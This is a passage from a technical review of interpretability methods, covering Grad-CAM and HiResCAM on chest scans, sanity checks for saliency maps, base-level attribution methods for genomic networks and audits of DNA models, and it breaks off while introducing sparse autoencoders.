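|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient 1) | 1 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | 3 | −2 |

The score is 3 − 2 = 1. Grad-CAM highlights the second position most strongly, even though that position lowers the score from 3 to 1. HiResCAM's values have the right signs and add up to the score.

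Draelos and Carin computed HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps for the same network and the same chest CT scans, for two lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. A doctor looking at the Grad-CAM maps would have mistakenly concluded that the network was using the wrong organ.

### What the guarantee covers

If the map comes from the last convolutional layer and exactly one fully connected layer follows, HiResCAM provably highlights only positions that raised the score. There is no such guarantee for earlier layers or for networks with several fully connected layers. Average pooling may come between the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layer, but then CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map, apart from its scale and the ReLU. Standard DenseNets and ResNets, which are common in medical imaging, end with average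 pooling and one fully connected layer, so the choice among the three methods hardly matters for them.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to positions in the last feature maps, not to pixels. *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT* describes a Grad-CAM map of 4 by 4 values, enlarged 28-fold to cover the scan. Each value may also depend on a much larger part of the image than the square it covers.

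Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how well class activation maps agree with the effect of changing the pixels. The three classifiers tested all end in average pooling and one fully connected layer. Qiu covered each cell of a 16 by 16 grid with the image's average brightness, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared these changes with the heat map. The rank correlations for CAM and Grad-CAM were only 0.14 to 0.22. Images with grey squares are unusual inputs, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the maps are still only a rough guide to which pixels matter.

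Where the proof doesn't apply, HiResCAM may even do worse than Grad-CAM. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested both on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches of each scan, starting with the most highlighted, and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A lower value means the map highlighted patches the model needed. With the patches excluded from the transformer's attention calculation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, HiResCAM 0.417 and a random order 0.512. With the patches painted black instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order 0.355, so this version of the test barely distinguished Grad-CAM from a random order. The model also classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly.

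### Comparisons with radiologists

The best-known comparison is by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others did the same as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods tested, but on average its overlap with the outlines was 26.6% worse than the benchmark's, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The hit rate is the share of maps whose hottest point falls inside the outline. For support devices, the network's AUC was 0.969 but the hit rate was only 0.357. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the networks or the maps caused the poor localisation.

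A larger study from November 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, narrows this down. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a DenseNet and a transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. On 520 findings from the same benchmark, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Because the DenseNet ends in average pooling, its Grad-CAM map shows the positive part of an exact division of the score among image regions. Gradient averaging therefore can't explain the DenseNet's misses. Either the network used evidence outside the outline, or the evidence shifted position as it passed through the convolutional layers to a map of only 10 by 10 values.

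The results also varied widely between findings. The DenseNet's hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital and 5.3% for pleural thickening on X-rays from Vietnam. A high hit rate for hearts means little, because the heart is always in about the same place. Qiu drew a box around the hottest region of each map and compared it with same-sized boxes that were shifted, placed at random or centred. With a lenient criterion of 10% overlap, a box at a fixed position was correct for every enlarged heart.

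On the other seven findings, CAM and Grad-CAM beat the best moved box on only two to four, depending on the network and the overlap measure. On another dataset, radiologists beat it on four to seven out of seven or eight findings, so the task is possible. The test is strict because Qiu chose the best moved box for each finding after seeing the results.

Some studies report much better agreement. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.91 on 912 images. Radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the maps, and they read the scans about 25% faster. However, they always read the scans first without the maps, so familiarity may account for some of the improvement.

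On medical images, biological match means how well a map overlaps with an outline, and this can conflict with faithfulness. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs, using networks without average pooling. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% for one network), although only HiResCAM's maps were provably faithful. Crowdworkers mostly judged the Grad-CAM highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Qiu found the same conflict on X-rays. Multiplying CAM by a map from a separate network, trained without diagnoses, improved agreement with radiologists at loose thresholds but lowered the correlation with the classifier's responses from 0.22 to 0.15.

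### Can a map warn of a mistake?

Hospitals might still find an imperfect map useful if it looked odd whenever the model was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per model at the training hospital and two external sites. For each map, they divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the chest's share of the image, so a map that highlights the background gets a low value.

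At the training hospital, this value could not separate the DenseNet's correct positive findings from its false ones (AUC 0.484). The model's confidence did somewhat better (0.646). On the Vietnamese X-rays the value was informative (0.618), but the relationship was the reverse of the one the error detector had learned at the training hospital, so including the value lowered the detector's AUC by 0.023. Across both models and all three sites, the data rule out a gain of more than 0.011.

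Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence for the disease, which usually lies in the chest too. Their measure is crude because it treats any location in the chest as plausible. A radiologist looking at the exact location might notice more, but the study did not test this with real readers.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

A map that explains a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. To test this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the resulting maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

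Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative gradients at every ReLU, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. A map can therefore show a convincing outline of a bird without containing any information about what the network learned.

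Radiology researchers soon repeated the weight test on their own data. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), five of eight methods failed on one dataset and two of eight on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the data and the task, which might explain why the number varied. Even Guided Backpropagation passed on specially designed tasks, such as classifying images with several objects of which only one determined the label.

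*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* reports that LeGrad, a method for transformers, failed a randomisation test. Randomising the network's last block changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the new maps had correlations above 0.93 with the old ones. The maps based on gradients and activations passed, but passing is less informative than failing, and the paper calls it "a weak guarantee".

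CAM passes the randomisation test almost automatically. The map is a sum of feature maps weighted by the last layer's weights, so random weights produce a random mixture. The maps of Chapagai and colleagues passed easily, with correlations of 0.03 for the DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer after randomising the last layer, although the same kind of maps failed to identify the models' mistakes.

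### Shortcuts exposed and missed

Many people use heat maps to look for shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists chest drains and the letters that mark left and right as shortcuts in chest X-rays. A drain is a treatment, so a network that relies on it recognises patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. According to *RoentMod* (2025), heat maps have exposed visible shortcuts in medical networks, but experts have to look through large sets of maps to find them.

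An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows Grad-CAM succeeding under ideal conditions. A network learned to recognise cars by a white square in the corner of the image. When the square was present, Grad-CAM's hottest point always fell on it. When the square was absent, the hottest point still fell on the same corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain gradients. The book counts this in Grad-CAM's favour because the map reveals the network's reliance on that corner even without the square. It also means that the map can highlight a place where an image contains no evidence for the class.

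In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts and tested how reliably explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what they were. The methods were ineffective, especially for shortcuts with no distinct shape, such as a blurred background. Some maps also suggested a shortcut that the network did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, found that explanations contain a significant amount of information about unknown shortcuts. Both results can be right, since a statistical measure may pick up differences that people miss when they look at individual maps.

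A class activation map shows only location, so it can also highlight the correct region when the network is using the wrong feature there. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers tested networks by hiding parts of medical images. The effect on accuracy gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but none for glaucoma, an eye disease. The researchers warn, however, that a network could focus on the correct part of the eye and still use the wrong feature.

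### Genes laid out as a picture

Some biologists use image networks on data that have no natural layout, such as gene expression, a measure of how active each gene is. *DeepInsight* describes how to turn expression data into pictures. The method places genes with similar expression close together on a plane and divides the plane into a grid of pixels. Each sample's expression values set the brightness of the pixels, and the layout is the same for every sample.

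In *DeepFeature*, Sharma, Lysenko and colleagues (2021) used CAM on such pictures to select, from 19,086 genes, those that distinguish ten types of cancer. For each type, they merged the hottest regions of all its samples and listed the genes in the merged region. They could then shorten the list by repeating the process with only the selected genes.

They tried three layouts. t-SNE and PHATE are algorithms that place similar items near each other, and Snowfall is an extra step that moves genes from crowded pixels into nearby empty ones.

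| Layout | Genes selected | Genes per cancer type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, shorter list | 962 | 307–679 | 97.6% |
| t-SNE, longer list | 1,914 | 405–1,571 | 96.6% |
| t-SNE with Snowfall | 1,806 | 930–1,450 | 97.9% |
| PHATE | 1,569 | 24–621 | 96.8% |

The accuracy varied by only 1.3 percentage points, but the gene lists were very different. With PHATE, the list for one cancer type contained 24 genes, while with Snowfall every type had at least 930. Other settings also differed between the runs, so the layout may not explain all of these differences.

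The layout affects which genes the map selects. Genes that share a pixel have their values averaged, so the network can't distinguish them and the map can only select them together. The heat map is also much coarser than the picture. If it had 10 by 10 values, like the X-ray maps above, each value would cover about 190 of the 19,086 genes on average. Even if the network relies on a single gene, the map therefore also selects the genes that the layout places next to it.

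This also makes the biological evidence for the method harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that the genes it selected overlapped with more known cancer gene sets than those selected by logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. But the layout puts genes with similar expression side by side, and such genes often work together, so even a random patch of the picture would tend to contain related genes. Comparing the selected regions with random patches of the same size would show how much of the result comes from the network.

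*Novel applications of Convolutional Neural Networks in the age of Transformers* criticises DeepInsight for letting genes overlap, and introduces DeepMapper, which gives each gene its own pixel. This avoids averaging the values of genes that share a pixel, but a coarse heat map would still select neighbouring pixels together. Users can avoid this by choosing a method that scores individual pixels.

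### From X-rays to DNA

DNA has a natural order, so researchers don't have to invent a layout, but coarse maps are a bigger problem than in radiology. A 10 by 10 map can locate a heart. In the Basset-like network described earlier, each third-layer entry depends on 132 bases, which can hold several binding sites, and changing a single base can destroy one of them.

Global max-pooling, which the networks for the 422 binding experiments used, also makes HiResCAM and Grad-CAM differ. Suppose a filter scores 3 at a complete motif and 2 at a partial one, and its weight in the last layer is 1. Only the 3 reaches the last layer, so the gradients are 1 and 0. HiResCAM gives 3 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and gives 1.5 and 1, so it highlights a partial motif that contributed nothing to the score. Neither map shows that destroying the complete motif would lower the score by only 1,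 since the pooling would then pass on the 2 from the partial motif.

Many genomic networks also fall outside HiResCAM's guarantee, including AlphaGenome, because of its transformers, and any network with two fully connected layers.

Qiu's comparison with moved boxes would be easy to adapt to sequences. In the data for Basset and for the 422 experiments, the site of interest lies in the middle of the sequence, so a map that always highlighted the middle would appear to find binding sites. A shortcut based on GC content would be harder to detect because, like a blurred background, it can be spread over the whole input, so a heat map may have no particular place to highlight.

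Geneticists have an advantage when they check a class activation map by changing the input, because replacing one stretch of bases with another always gives a sequence that could exist, though it may not resemble the training data. A black square placed over part of a scan, by contrast, is unlike anything in a patient's body.

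## Tracing a prediction back to individual bases

Class activation maps are coarse because they start from the feature maps of a deep layer. Attribution methods instead score each base of the input, and are the usual way to study what the deeper layers of a genomic network have learned. Interpreting those layers directly rarely works, because training spreads a motif over many filters.

Each base's score combines the effects of all filters and layers, so it doesn't matter which filter contains which fragment of a motif. Researchers draw each base as a letter whose height is its score, and a motif appears as a run of tall letters, but the picture doesn't show which channel was responsible.

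### Four ways to score a base

The most direct method is in silico mutagenesis. A program replaces each base in turn with the other three, runs the network on every altered sequence and records how much the prediction changes. For a 600-base Basset input, this takes 1,800 extra predictions. Testing every pair of changes would take about 1.6 million, and Liu and colleagues note that the method misses interactions between bases because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

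Saliency uses the gradient, the slope of the prediction with respect to each entry of the one-hot grid. A single backward pass gives all 2,400 slopes for a 600-base sequence. But a slope describes the effect of a very small change, while a mutation changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Saliency and mutagenesis can therefore disagree wherever the network's response is nonlinear.

DeepLIFT, which ranked motif filters slightly better than DeepResolve, compares the sequence with a reference, such as a shuffled copy, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output, dividing each difference among the unit's inputs according to how much they contributed.

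Integrated gradients also needs a reference *r*. It moves from *r* to the real sequence *x* in small steps, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in each entry:

*IG*(*i*, *n*) = (*x*(*i*, *n*) − *r*(*i*, *n*)) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*(*i*, *n*) [*r* + *t*(*x* − *r*)] d*t*,

where *f* is the prediction and *t* runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the sequence. With both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the two predictions.

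A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose *h*₁ and *h*₂ each correspond to a different motif, and each is 1 if its motif is present and 0 if it is absent. The sequence contains both motifs and the reference contains neither. One network computes the smaller of 1 and *h*₁ + *h*₂, so either motif is enough for a prediction of 1. Another computes ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1), so both are required. Both networks predict 1 for the sequence.

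| Scores of the two motifs | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| In silico mutagenesis (drop in prediction) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Saliency | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When either motif alone is enough, destroying one doesn't change the prediction, so mutagenesis makes both look irrelevant. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give credit to both motifs, but their scores are the same under both rules. All four methods work as intended. Nagai and colleagues explain that some attribution methods measure how sensitive the prediction is to local changes, while others estimate additive contributions.

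*Beyond Motif Localization* (2026) tested five attribution methods on synthetic DNA with known rules about the order, spacing and combination of motifs, and introduced a score for whether the positive and negative attributions satisfy the rule's logic. The maps located the motifs well but scored poorly on logic when a rule required several motifs together or depended on context. The table shows one possible reason. Another is that some networks had learned a different rule from the one that generated the data, in which case even a faithful map would fail the check.

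The study also found that saliency maps kept their structure as the networks' parameters were progressively randomised, much as Guided Backpropagation's maps did on photographs. Some of what looks convincing in a saliency map may therefore depend little on what the network learned in training.

### Gradients that point away from DNA

In silico mutagenesis only runs the network on sequences that could exist, but a gradient also depends on how the network behaves on nearby inputs that don't represent any sequence. When real DNA is encoded, the four entries in each column always add up to 1. The network never trains on inputs where they don't, so it can behave arbitrarily there without losing accuracy. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* shows that this adds random noise to the gradients.

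Adding *c* · (*x*(A) + *x*(C) + *x*(G) + *x*(T) − 1) for one position to a network's output doesn't change any predictions, because the term is zero for every real sequence, but it raises each of the four gradients at that position by *c*. If *c* is 0.5, gradients of 0.2, −0.1, 0 and −0.1 become 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, which makes an unimportant position look important.

The correction is to subtract the average of the four gradients at each position:

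*g*′(*i*, *n*) = *g*(*i*, *n*) − ¼ Σ *g*(*i*, *k*),

where the sum runs over the four bases *k*. In the example, the average is 0.5 and the original values return. The differences between bases, which estimate the effect of a mutation, stay the same throughout.

This doesn't help if the network responds erratically to real sequences. Nagai and colleagues point out that training rewards accurate predictions, not smooth responses, so gradients can be unstable even in a network that predicts well. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) measured the consequences in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*. They trained 390 networks on sequences with planted motifs and kept the 327 with an AUC of at least 0.97. For each network, they divided the average score at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere.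 This ratio varied widely and did not correlate with accuracy on test data.

Real data have no planted motifs to check the maps against, so Majdandzic and colleagues proposed measuring how consistent the maps are. One of their two measures compares the frequencies of the 6-base sequences found at the top 10% of positions in each map with their frequencies in the data as a whole. The value is high when a network's maps repeatedly highlight the same few sequences. On the planted data, the measure broadly tracked the ratio. Among 26 networks trained on human accessibility data, the most accurate did not have the most consistent maps.

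Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a network this way can favour one that learns a few motifs well over one that learns many. A clean map also isn't necessarily more faithful to the network than a noisy one. If stray bases really do affect a network's predictions, a noisy map correctly shows a flaw in the network.

### From maps to motifs

An attribution map explains one prediction. Most researchers use TF-MoDISco to find patterns that recur across thousands of maps. It cuts out short high-scoring segments, called seqlets, and compares them, allowing for shifts in position. It then groups similar seqlets, aligns each group and averages it into a motif. The result can look like an ordinary sequence logo, but when the software averages the scores, the letters show how much each base contributed to the predictions rather than how often it occurred.

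Cutting the maps into segments discards the arrangement of motifs along the sequence. In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025) preserve this arrangement by clustering whole maps. Their method, SEAM, typically generates 100,000 variants of a single stretch of DNA, with 10% of the bases mutated at random. It computes an attribution map for each variant, groups similar maps and averages the maps in each group, which also reduces noise.

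The mutations in each group show which bases define it. At a position that makes no difference, 90% of the variants keep the original base, which gives an entropy of 0.63 bits. An entropy near zero means the pattern in that group depends on the base, while a high entropy means the group consists of variants whose mutations have destroyed a motif. In one fruit fly enhancer, SEAM identified a single mutation that turned an activating AP-1 motif into a site for the repressor TTK and sharply reduced the predicted activity.

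Seitz and colleagues also found a diffuse background signal that hardly changed between groups. At the promoter of the human gene *PPIF*, it followed the GC content, and subtracting it made the motifs clearer. The background signals were very similar in models trained on DNase-seq and ATAC-seq, which they take as a sign of real biology. The similarity makes an artefact of one enzyme unlikely, but both networks could have learned the same correlation between GC content and accessibility as a shortcut.

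### Where in the profile a base acts

Many newer models predict a profile, the amount of signal at each base, instead of one label per sequence. Attribution methods need a single number to explain, so users usually summarise the profile first. Nagai and colleagues warn that the choice of summary can strongly affect the resulting attribution map.

In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) explain each position of the profile separately instead of summarising the profile first. Their method, PISA, uses DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT that averages over several references, to produce a grid of scores *P*(*i* → *j*) for the effect of input base *i* on the signal at position *j*. In their software, BPReveal, the scores are in natural-logarithm units, so 0.69 corresponds to a doubling.

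In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that PISA is just DeepSHAP without the usual summing. McAnany and colleagues agreed that the computation is trivial and said the novelty lies in the idea and its applications. Leaving out the sum reveals effects that would otherwise cancel. If a motif lowers the signal by 2 at its centre and raises it by 1 on either side, its total score is zero. In fruit fly embryos, McAnany and colleagues found a repeat of the bases C and A that creates a dip in accessibility about 50 bases wide, with slightly raised edges. At one well-studied enhancer, the repeat did not show up in the ordinary map. Simulated mutations of 712 such repeats flattened the dip but hardly changed the total signal.

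PISA can also expose experimental bias. MNase-seq maps nucleosomes, the units of DNA wound around histones, with an enzyme that digests the exposed DNA between them. The enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others, and a network has to learn this bias to predict the data well. Because only the bases next to a cut affect the enzyme, the bias appears in the PISA grid as a narrow diagonal band.

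McAnany and colleagues used this to remove the bias from a model of yeast DNA. They trained the model to predict the left and right ends of the fragments separately. A base that helps position a nucleosome should affect both ends equally, but a base that attracts the enzyme affects only the end beside it. They therefore shifted one grid by 179 bases, roughly the length of a fragment, and subtracted it from the other, which left mostly the enzyme's bias. They trained one model on that bias and a second on the remaining signal.

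Before the correction, TF-MoDISco returned real motifs mixed with many that only reflected the enzyme's preferences. Afterwards, it found motifs with known effects on nucleosomes, including those of the proteins Abf1 and Reb1. The uncorrected motifs may have accurately reflected what the first model had learned, but many had nothing to do with how cells organise their DNA.

The team also used the corrected model to design three mutations predicted to shift a nucleosome in the yeast *PHO5* promoter, and the nucleosome moved as predicted in living cells. One of two further designs also worked. These experiments test the model's predictions more than they test the PISA pictures, which, as another reviewer noted, played a limited role in the design.

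### How often researchers check their maps

Laboratory tests like these are rare. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract the interpretation methods and checks from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. In a sample of 100 papers, its answers agreed with a manual reading in 98% of cases. Of the 3,575 papers, 86% used a single interpretation method and 2.81%, about 100, tested the results in a laboratory. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, and most showed one to three successful examples. The search also covered work on proteins, RNA and gene expression, so the figures describe genomics broadly.

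To find out what such habits might cause researchers to miss, Zhou and colleagues tested five methods on three pretrained DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3). They fine-tuned the models to predict the binding of five transcription factors (CTCF, MAX, GATA1, SP1 and TBP). The methods were mutagenesis, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the input, and the categorical Jacobian measures how changing one position affects the model's predictions at others.

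The methods often disagreed. Averaged over models and factors, the highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373, for mutagenesis and LIME. The correlation between integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian was −0.021. Zhou and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses only one method risks relying on an arbitrary view of the model.

The correlations probably exaggerate the problem, although the warning is fair. Most positions in a sequence lie outside the binding site, and if their scores are close to zero, their ranks are largely noise. The 20 highest-scoring positions are more informative. For DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the average Jaccard similarity between the two lists, which is the number of shared positions divided by the number of distinct positions across both, was 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that similarity share about 13 positions, so Zhou and colleagues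 are wrong to interpret it as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. Han and Kim (2026) calculate a chance similarity of 0.020 in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, which corresponds to fewer than one shared position.

Some of the remaining disagreement between methods is legitimate because they measure different things. *A comprehensive benchmark and guide for sequence-function interpretable deep learning models*, based on 369 ATAC-seq datasets, likewise concludes that different interpretation methods suit different situations.

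### Deleting the evidence

Zhou and colleagues tested faithfulness by deletion and insertion. The deletion test replaces bases with N, the symbol for an unknown base, starting with the highest-scoring one. As in the test that removed patches from breast MRI scans, a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts with a sequence of only Ns and restores the bases in the same order, so a larger area is better.

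Integrated gradients generally performed best on Nucleotide Transformer, but no method was best in every case. For SP1 and TBP, the deletion areas were close to 1 for all five methods. Zhou and colleagues infer that none of them reliably found the features behind these predictions.

Han and Kim point out that a deletion curve is only meaningful if removing all the evidence brings the prediction below the decision boundary. They fine-tuned their own models for the same five factors and checked this with integrated gradients. For CTCF, the prediction for a fully masked sequence of 512 Ns was still 0.596, so the model classified it as bound. When the high-scoring bases were deleted first, the prediction started at 0.676, fell to 0.555 after 32 deletions and rose to 0.767 after 128. Deleting bases in random order lowered it more at the first step, to 0.401. For the other four factors, predictions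 for the fully masked sequence were between 0.032 and 0.200, and deleting the high-scoring bases first had a clearly larger effect than deleting at random.

DNABERT-2 has an additional problem because it reads DNA in tokens of several bases. Replacing 50 of 512 bases with N raises the average number of tokens from about 112 to 186. The prediction may then change because the model splits the sequence into different tokens, regardless of which bases were replaced.

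The CTCF result doesn't necessarily undermine the audit, since the audit's main deletion results come from Nucleotide Transformer, which Han and Kim did not test. The areas for SP1 and TBP are more suspicious, because an area close to 1 means the probability stayed high through nearly all of the masking. Perhaps the model classifies even a mostly masked sequence as bound, in which case no map could have scored well. Running the model once on a fully masked sequence would test this.

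### Binding sites found by chance

The audit also tested whether the highest-scoring bases fell within known binding sites. For each bound sequence, Zhou and colleagues took the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and calculated how much of it overlapped the binding site recorded in UniBind, a database based on experiments. On Nucleotide Transformer, the median overlap for CTCF was above 0.5 with every method. For MAX and GATA1 it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and for SP1 and TBP it was nearly always close to zero.

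Han and Kim object that even a meaningless map achieves some overlap. A stretch of *L* bases can start at *N* − *L* + 1 positions in a sequence of *N* bases. An exact hit counts as 1, and a stretch that is off by *d* bases counts as (*L* − *d*)/*L*. Added up over all possible shifts, these values come to *L*, so the average overlap by chance is

*π* = *L*/(*N* − *L* + 1).

With 512-base sequences, the chance level is 0.0385 for CTCF's 19-base motif and 0.0199 for MAX's 10-base motif. Across 268 factors, it ranges from 0.0118 to 0.0427, a 3.6-fold difference that depends only on motif length. Binding sites also tend to lie near the middle of the sequences, so Han and Kim calculated a second, higher chance level from the sites' actual positions. They then rescaled the measured overlap *s* as (*s* − *π*)/(1 − *π*), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match.

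| Factor | Measured overlap | Chance level | Adjusted overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

Han and Kim are inconsistent about where these values came from. They present the values as measurements on their own models, but in their list of limitations they describe them as read off the audit's plot. Their own repeated training runs gave similar results, which supports the first account.

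Zhou and colleagues chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases and GATA1 as a hard one, because its motif is short. GATA1 now comes out ahead of MAX, but it was already ahead before the correction, so the correction didn't overturn this division, contrary to what Han and Kim argue. The chance levels differ by a large factor but only by about 0.03 in absolute terms, too little to reorder the three factors that have substantial overlap. The new order comes from measuring different models, and it is uncertain because GATA1's adjusted overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 over five training runs, and MAX's from 0.28 to 0.33 over three.

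Han and Kim also divided the values in the audit's plot by the chance levels, which makes CTCF, MAX and GATA1 almost equal, at 13 to 15 times chance. Applying their own rescaling formula to the same values gives about 0.57 for CTCF, 0.29 for MAX and 0.28 for GATA1, much closer to the audit's original results. The correction therefore changes those results little. The maps still find CTCF sites well, MAX and GATA1 sites less reliably, and SP1 and TBP sites no better than chance.

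Han and Kim's explanation for SP1 and TBP is a more serious challenge. Zhou and colleagues think the background composition of the DNA has confounded the maps, but Han and Kim suspect that the models hardly use these motifs because they can solve the task without them. If so, even a faithful map need not highlight the binding site.

Some evidence suggests that the SP1 and TBP models rely on shortcuts. For both proteins, simple classifiers based on the frequencies of short sequences came within 0.10 of the full model's AUC, whereas the gap for CTCF was 0.32. The TBP model gave random DNA an average score of 0.983, compared with 0.745 for real binding regions, and the SP1 model also scored random DNA higher. GC content alone barely separated bound from unbound sequences, so any shortcut must involve finer patterns. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* reports a related weakness in five DNA language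 models. Tests against scrambled sequences showed that they had not learned positional rules.

A high score for random DNA doesn't prove that a model ignores the motif. The MAX model gave random DNA a score of 0.861, almost as high as the 0.873 for real binding regions, yet the maps still found MAX sites far more often than expected by chance.

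## Sparse autoencoders on the activations of genomic models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate the unrelated patterns that a single channel of the original network may respond to. Because of this mixing, looking at channels one by one becomes less useful in deeper layers. Attribution maps don't show what the intermediate layers represent either. Researchers first used SAEs on language models, and have since trained them on DNA models and models of gene expression.

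### Several patterns in one channel

If every pattern needed its own channel, a layer could represent only as many patterns as it has channels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual account of how networks get round this limit, the superposition hypothesis. Each pattern corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed combination of values across many channels, and a layer can have far more directions than channels. In symbols, the activations at one position are

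*x* = Σ *a*(*j*) · *f*(*j*),

where *f*(*j*) is the direction of pattern *j* and *a*(*j*) is the strength of that pattern. Most of the *a*(*j*) are zero, because only a few patterns occur at any one position. This keeps the directions from interfering with each other too much.

Suppose a layer has two channels and three patterns to represent. A motif produces the activations (1, 0), GC-rich DNA produces (0, 1), and a repetitive sequence produces (0.6, 0.8). The first channel responds to both the motif and the repeat, so a logo built from every window where its activation exceeds half its maximum would mix the two.

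### Encoder, top-k rule and decoder

An SAE takes the activations at one position and rewrites them as a few active features from a large learned set. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, uses a common version. The encoder first gives every feature a score:

*h* = *W*enc(*x* − *μ*) + *b*,

where *μ* is the average activation in the training data. The top-k rule keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives a mostly empty list *z*. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations:

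*x̂* = *W*dec *z* + *μ*.

Each column of *W*dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², while the network under study stays fixed. Training requires no biological labels.

Some versions replace the top-k rule with ReLU and a penalty on the total size of the feature activations. BatchTopK instead keeps the highest *kB* scores across a batch of *B* positions, so a complicated position can have more active features than a simple one.

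In the two-channel example, let the encoder and decoder both contain the three true directions, with *μ* and *b* at zero and *k* = 1.

| In the DNA | Activations | Scores for motif, GC, repeat | Feature kept | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.6 | motif | (1, 0) |
| GC-rich stretch | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.8 | GC | (0, 1) |
| Repeat | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | repeat | (0.6, 0.8) |
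| Motif in a GC-rich stretch | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1.4 | repeat | (0.84, 1.12) |

The SAE separates the patterns correctly when they occur alone. In the last row, it falsely detects a repeat, although the reconstruction loss is only 0.04, or 2% of the squared length of the activations.

Korznikov and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and made some directions much more common than others, as in real data. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. Ordinary TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. If genomic activations behave like this, an SAE is most likely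 to miss rare motifs.

Researchers also choose the number of features. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* describes a search over 31 settings for an SAE on Evo 2, with 2,048 to 32,768 features and *k* between 4 and 128. The number of features a model is said to "contain" therefore depends heavily on the settings.

### Drawing and naming a feature

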